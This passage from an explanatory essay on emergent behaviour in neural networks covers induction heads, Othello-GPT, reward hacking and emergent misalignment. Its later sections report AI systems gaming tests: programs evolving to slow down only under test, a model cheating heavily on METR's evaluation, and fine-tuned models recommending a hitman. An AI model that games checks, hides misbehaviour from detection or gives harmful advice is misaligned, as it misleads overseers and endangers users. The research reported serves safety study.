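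This is the kind of internal procedure that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because five frequencies replace a table of 12,769 sums. But it counts against emergence by Bedau's definition. It is still hard to derive which frequencies the network will use in a given training run. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how these features arise from random starting weights through what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism.

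### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B before, the head makes B more probable after the next A. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, and we can follow the two in the sequence "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", treating each word as one token:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
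2. At the final "Mrs", the induction head gives most weight to any position that contains the information "Mrs came before". This is the position of "Dursley", so the head makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

Induction heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. This works just as well for random tokens that never appeared together in training, but it can also produce wrong predictions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested models on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Once the heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

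Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not by scores on few-shot prompts. In models with at least two layers, this advantage was below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed neither, as expected if induction heads need two layers.

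Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same point in training, but this is weak evidence that the heads cause the learning. Both could have a common cause, such as the models learning to combine layers in general. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of some models to give each head direct access to information about the previous token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed induction heads from small trained models that had only attention layers, and almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not remove heads from their largest models, for which the evidence was mainly correlational.

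*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing on artificial token sequences, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than it did with them. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence that the models need induction heads for that task, but answering few-shot exam questions may also require other circuits.

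In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) gave a partial theory of when these heads form. They proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task moves its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input length. Baherwani and colleagues and Howe saw sudden improvement on tasks in which models continue repeated sequences, which require the same sort of copying that induction heads perform.

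### Interfering with a structure as it forms

Removing a part from a finished network doesn't show whether the network needed that part to learn. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead interfered during the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. To fill in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, for instance, one head might attend to "builds" and another to "ugly".

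This specialisation appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model began to do much better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting correct answers.

To test whether the structure caused the ability, they added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 0.5 on the grammar test.

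| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score and removed the jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, although the model still scored 0.67, so it learned a good deal without it. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discouraged the model from using the most informative words in a sentence, which could have harmed its grammar whether or not specialised heads formed. Rewarding the structure left the grammar score unchanged and made the loss much worse.

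The brief penalty gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, though this advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues explain the result as competition between strategies. At about 6,000 steps, the model trained with the penalty found another way to lower its loss. Grammatical structure appeared early and strongly if they lifted the penalty before then, but never appeared abruptly if they lifted it long afterwards. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models. A developer therefore can't work out which structures a model has from its final training objective alone, because they also depend on what the model learned earlier.

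### From single jumps to smooth curves

If models learn in jumps, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the kth most useful unit matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that lacking it costs the same amount of loss each time. Once a model has learned the first n units, the remaining loss is proportional to

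1/(n + 1)^(1+α) + 1/(n + 2)^(1+α) + …, or roughly 1/(αn^α).

If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this has the same form as the scaling law for loss. When α is 1, for example, doubling n halves the remaining loss. The model learns each unit suddenly, but each reduces the total loss so little that the curve looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues sorted a language model's predictions into such units and found tentative evidence that their frequency of use roughly followed the required pattern.

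Later theories keep the units but change how models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. Its "Domino" model, in which a network learns the nth skill after a time proportional to n, seems closer to published scaling laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the pattern of frequencies from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn many units gradually and in parallel. If so, a task can consist of discrete parts without the model learning any of them suddenly.

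A jump can also come from combining skills that improve gradually. Suppose a task requires three independent skills. If the success rate of each rises from 50% to 90%, the success rate of the whole task rises from 12.5% to 73%. Okawa and colleagues made this argument in 2023 for image-generating networks that had to combine properties such as shape and colour. The calculation resembles the one for exact-match scoring, but here partial credit wouldn't necessarily remove the jump, because a model that lacks one of the skills may produce nothing useful. Chen and colleagues give a chess example from BIG-Bench, in which only large models could find a checkmating move, but smaller ones had been getting steadily better at making legal moves.

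Percolation is a mathematical model of how random links join separate points into clusters. With an average of half a link per point, all the clusters are small. Above an average of one, a giant cluster appears, and at two it contains about 80% of the points. In language, the points could be things and their properties, and a link could join any two that appear together in the training text. A model that sees enough pairs might be able to judge combinations it has never seen. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this idea to transformers trained on an artificial language. Unlike the multiplication of skills, percolation predicts a threshold even when every link matters equally and the number of links grows at a constant rate.

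### Does Othello-GPT have a board?

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. More than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

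The researchers used probes to look for a board inside the network. These are small classifiers trained to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a nonlinear probe, which can detect complicated patterns, worked better than a simpler linear one. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because of the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white, and a linear probe is enough when the labels do the same. The researchers could also control the network's moves by adding vectors to its activity that altered the internal board.

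These interventions matter because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer, one-head model made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of deeper models. But altering the board representation didn't change the small model's moves as expected, although it did in a four-layer model. So neither mostly legal play nor a readable board shows that a network uses a world model.

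Sceptics reply that even the larger networks may rely on a collection of local heuristics, such as a rule that a player can move to an empty C3 if D3 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because only about a thousand such rules, one for every possible line on the board, would define legal moves exactly. The rules would also need the state of each square as input, so they could work alongside an internal board.

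Later work fits such a mixture. The 2023 study of linear representations found hints that several circuits predict legal moves near the end of a game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow particular rules, but it also describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to choose a move.

The interventions showed that the larger networks contain a representation of the board and use it. The board is a good summary in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, because many different orders of moves lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. The interventions don't show whether the networks update this representation by a compact general method or by a long list of special cases.

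### A workspace that nobody designed

Researchers cannot yet describe a large language model as completely as they can describe the network that adds modulo 113, but they can look for a structure that organises part of the model's activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports one that resembles the workspace in global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to many of them at once, for uses such as speech and deliberate reasoning.

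To find the J-space, researchers calculated a direction of internal activity for every token in the model's vocabulary. On average across 1,000 prompts, activity in a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The J-space is the part of the activity made up of a few of these directions.

In one test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

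Activity outside the J-space also contains information about each concept, so the team compared the effects of swapping the J-space part and swapping the rest. In a task where the model had to think of an item and name it, the J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's representation. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

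The model can do much without the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Blocking the most active J-space directions hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice exams, but the strongest version of this blocking reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

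The method selects directions by their effect on what the model might say, so a connection with verbal reports was to be expected. It doesn't guarantee that the model will use the same directions for unspoken reasoning, or that it will write Spanish without them. Those findings support the view that the J-space deserves its own level of description, because a few words can predict how an answer will change. But when the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 types of question, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. The researchers also can't tell in advance which tasks will depend on the J-space.

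Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything that the theory ascribes to the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate specialised systems, and information passes through its layers in one direction for each token. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report was still changing during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. A blog post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps check the method but not the wider claims.

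### What carries over from small networks

Exact mechanisms can vary even among small networks that learn the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings led to different circuits for modular addition. Grokking also varies with the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure that tracks grokking well in addition is not the right one for multiplication. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), the delay before generalisation became less pronounced as the number of inputs to be added rose from two to five.

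Grokking also depends on conditions that are unusual for language models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand sums thousands of times. When they gave networks enough different examples, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. Sudden abilities in large models therefore may not all have formed unnoticed while the model relied on a memorised solution.

Induction heads generalise better across models, since they appear in models of many sizes and removing them has similar effects in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Methods also generalise. In both Othello-GPT and Claude, researchers swapped internal representations and checked whether behaviour changed to match. Such tests can be informative without revealing the whole algorithm. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively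 later layers. This shows the order in which the model reaches its results, but not how it adds 4 to 17.

Evidence about how structures form is weakest for large models. Chen and colleagues could train BERT repeatedly with a structure suppressed, and Olsson and colleagues could change the design of small transformers and retrain them, but doing the same with a frontier model would cost far more. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with a version given further training, and found that the latter's J-space contained reactions such as empathy or concern about safety while it was still reading a user's message. Comparing two finished models can show that training changed the contents of the J-space, but not whether the J-space itself formed gradually or suddenly.

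## Behaviour that an objective rewards but nobody specified

Training can favour behaviour that a system's designers never listed or imagined. In both simulated evolution and reinforcement learning, a program tries varied behaviours, a formula scores them, and the program makes high-scoring behaviour more common in the next round. The formula measures only what its designers wrote down, so any behaviour that scores well counts as a success.

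*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Researchers tried it on a sorting program and scored each repaired version by whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.

A search often ends with such a shortcut because shortcuts are easier to find than the intended solution. Suppose one random change in a million repairs the program properly, and one in a thousand produces a shortcut with the same perfect score. A search that stops at its first perfect score will end with the shortcut about 99.9% of the time.

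### Surprises from simulated evolution

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump, so he scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

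Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A tower that stood still would now score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better than before, but they weren't jumping either. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot had started lowest, so a longer pole earned a higher score.

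Charles Ofria studied how self-copying programs that compete for computing time evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The programs could also evolve to copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, which would confuse the results. He therefore paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

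Ofria ran mutant programs in a test environment and deleted those that copied themselves quickly there. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. This could evolve without foresight because ordinary competition still favoured fast copying outside the test, so any mutation that made a program slow only during the test was an advantage.

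Ofria next gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary environment. Some programs then performed the speed-increasing tasks at random, only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

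These stories show that selection can exploit a gap in a measure. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The researchers also warn that hindsight will lead readers to overestimate how predictable each result was.

### Hide-and-seek

Krcah's scoring rule stayed the same throughout each run, but when learners compete, each one's progress changes which behaviours earn the others a reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. At each step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for straying too far from the play area.

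The play area contained walls, two ramps and between three and nine movable boxes. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both.

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy | Problem for the other team |
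|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Hiders need cover |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | Seekers cannot see in |
| 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to jump over the shelter's walls | Walls no longer protect the hiders |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Seekers cannot bring a ramp to the shelter |
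| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Any loose box can carry a seeker |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | None that the seekers solved |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. An agent could ride a box because it could push itself along without touching the ground, and any box it was holding beneath it moved too.

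All six stages appeared in the average of three independent runs, and again when each agent had its own network. But fewer stages appeared when the team varied the layout of the play area less from game to game, and training failed when each update used too few games. The sequence therefore depends on a varied environment and enough experience as well as on the reward.

### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

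Reinforcement learning can lengthen a language model's reasoning without scoring the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. It instructed the model to reason before answering. For mathematics, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format.

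The training method, called GRPO, generated 16 responses to each question and compared their rewards. It gave each response an advantage,

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation),

then made the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If one response out of 16 is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.25. If none is correct and they all follow the format, the rewards are equal, and training has no reason to prefer one to another. Nobody has to reward checking for its own sake, because responses that catch their own errors will be correct more often.

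Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Responses grew much longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches. The researchers also describe an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often as it reconsidered its work. Accuracy and length both rose sharply at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at that point.

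Other teams found more gradual changes. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that reflective words became steadily more common over 1,800 training steps, and that some self-reflection was already present at step 10. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training and a gradual increase afterwards.

### Did the base model already do this?

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Even before that training, its responses included "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often, but those that did weren't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included a large amount of written-out reasoning and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's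 models.

Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO can lengthen responses because it divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so wrong answers tend to grow during training. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned as well as before. Part of the growth in length may therefore come from a flaw in the formula rather than from better reasoning.

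Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from recovering abilities that the prompt had suppressed. When Liu and colleagues gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the question, it averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests, but it averaged 0.0% when they added DeepSeek's instructions around the question. Training that begins with those instructions can raise the score substantially just by teaching the model to handle them.

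*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces where models get the word "wait". The researchers examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 models the word remained rarer than once in 20,000 tokens. Other phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted the word after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

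OLMo-3, an open model with saved copies from each stage of training, wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main training on text and about 4 times after a later stage whose data included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13. Kou and colleagues can trace the first increase to a stage of training but not to particular examples. The word is also an imperfect sign of self-correction, because a model can check a step without writing it. Still, the results show that large gains in accuracy don't require this sign, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes it more frequent in models that already show it.

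### One attempt or many

Even if the habit of self-correction comes from earlier data, reinforcement learning might enable a model to solve problems it couldn't before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, the model's chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

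A model can get better at single attempts and worse at many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, however, could extend the range of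 problems a model can solve.

With enough attempts, a model may guess the right answer by luck. To check for this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 out of 25 and the trained model to 23, so luck doesn't explain the base model's success there.

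The evidence that the two curves cross is weaker. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that the estimates for 50 and 51 attempts use almost the same data, so separate error bars can't establish a crossing. Yang requires statistical evidence that the trained model is ahead at one number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after Yang corrected for the number of tests.

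The token limit affects the comparison because an unfinished response counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer responses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for a trained version called DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, though the evidence was inconclusive, and did cross at 32,000.

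Yang then tested four trained models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between 11 and 63 attempts. The two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment on one small model, all four versions that Yang trained with GRPO fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

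Hard problems became easier on average, but the losses came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve and the trained model never did. For example, a base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the lost problems, the trained model usually settled on a single wrong answer. Giving it the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, seldom helped.

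Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making familiar steps more reliable can itself create a new ability. The success rates of independent steps multiply, so raising the rate for each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from about 0.24% to about 17%.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The models began to solve some problems they had previously failed on every attempt. Accuracy on the longer problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on their individual steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximised the average reward rather than the reward on each problem.

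Whether such an ability is new depends partly on how many attempts the test allows. Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts produce no solution. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would solve the problem at least once in about 27% of such tests, and in about 91% of tests with 1,000 attempts. Training therefore adds an ability that the base model didn't usefully have if the user needs an answer on the first attempt. If the user can check thousands of attempts, training mainly makes solutions faster to find, and the trained model may no longer solve a few problems that the base model could.

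### Cheating and the measurement of ability

Reward hacking is the same process with an unwelcome result. The risk depends on how easily a model can earn the reward without doing the task. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics and programming because it had found that neural networks that judged answers were vulnerable to reward hacking. It used such judges for qualities like helpfulness when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. But in the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

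Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

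| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The two larger figures therefore far exceed the length of any task in it. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its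 rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The evaluation doesn't show where the cheating came from. Testing doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must have had the tendency beforehand, plausibly from earlier training that rewarded similar shortcuts. But METR also thinks its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. Training that does reward cheating can lead to broad misalignment, well beyond the rewarded tasks.

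METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's programs show how this could happen without any plan to deceive. If developers keep changing a model until they detect no misbehaviour, they favour both good behaviour and undetected misbehaviour. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

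### Emergent or only unforeseen?

The pole creatures in Krcah's experiment and the box riding in hide-and-seek were both unforeseen, but neither is a good example of emergence. The creatures' behaviour can be fully described by the shape of the pole and the scoring rule. In Rushby's terms, they exposed an overlooked requirement, because Krcah wanted the creatures to jump and his formula didn't require it. Box riding was an overlooked interaction between the rules for moving and for grabbing. Each rule worked as designed, and their combined effect can be described in the same terms as the rules themselves.

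The sequence of strategies in hide-and-seek is a better candidate for a level of description that predicts behaviour. A few facts, such as whether the shelter is closed and the ramps are locked, explain why a new strategy succeeds, while an observer would learn very little from the network's 1.6 million weights. The sequence also depends on both teams, just as high prices can depend on competing pricing algorithms learning from each other. However, Baker and colleagues identified the stages by watching the agents, and they did not foresee the last two. To show that this description is predictive, someone would have to forecast the next stage in games that nobody had yet observed.

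Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents' skills were general. They retrained the agents on tasks such as navigation and building, and compared them with agents that had never played hide-and-seek. The experienced agents learned faster or did better on several tasks, but the differences were not large. This is weak support for generalisation, one of the conditions Krakauer and colleagues list for emergence.

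Self-correction in language models came largely from the training data, and reinforcement learning made it more frequent. Krakauer and colleagues would also want to know what happens inside a model when it corrects itself, which we can't learn by counting words in its output.

Cheating, meanwhile, is no longer even unforeseen. METR had a standard rule for scoring it before the evaluation began.

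## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it handles others. In an extreme case, called emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of flawed examples gives harmful answers on subjects the examples did not cover. Researchers discovered this by accident and still disagree about what causes it.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

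In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. One request was for a function to copy a file, and the code in the answer also gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy. The team had removed any mention of security from the requests.

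The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected. The team also asked it eight questions unrelated to code. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and it advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider a hitman.

Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on agreement with human values and on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

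The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but close to zero for GPT-4o-mini and very low for GPT-3.5. The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

To find out which feature of the data mattered, Betley and colleagues trained comparison models.

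| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Harmful answers on many subjects |
| Secure code in reply to similar requests | No similar effect |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests |

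The teaching examples are the most informative because they contain the same insecure code as the original data and differ only in what the user asked for, so insecure code alone can't be enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Giving someone flawed code without telling them is malicious or careless, while providing it for a lesson is helpful. A referee offers a simpler explanation in the journal's peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*: the mention of teaching is a strong cue of harmlessness that outweighs the flawed code. This explanation doesn't require the model to detect an intention.

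Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned another copy on the resulting lists. These often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions also began with a list of numbers and asked for a short list in reply. Similarly, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when they had to answer as a Python program.

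### Evidence about the speaker

The leading explanation starts with what a model learns from ordinary text:

1. Pre-training, the main stage of training on text, includes writing by doctors, villains, comedians and many other kinds of speaker. Representing what kind of speaker is writing helps the model predict the next token, so training favours such representations.
2. During fine-tuning, an unrequested security flaw is more typical of a malicious or reckless speaker than of a helpful one. Strengthening the representation of such a speaker makes the flawed code more probable and lowers the loss.
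3. The same representation also affects answers about medicine, marriage and politics, so strengthening it for code changes those answers too.

An invented calculation shows why the user's request matters. Suppose a malicious speaker is initially 1,000 times less probable than a helpful one, but three times as likely to write each piece of insecure code. After ten examples, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1,000, or about 59 to 1, in favour of the malicious speaker. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both speakers are about equally likely to provide it, so the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000.

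Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. The explanation is that strengthening an existing representation is an easy way to lower the loss.

### Features that researchers can turn up and down

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such representations in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity.

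The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers first found the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the model with each one, adding some of that feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote. Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

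Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for incorrect answers. This also caused broad misalignment, and the model's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so this suggests that training strengthened something the model already had.

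Changes inside the model can be visible before its answers change. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

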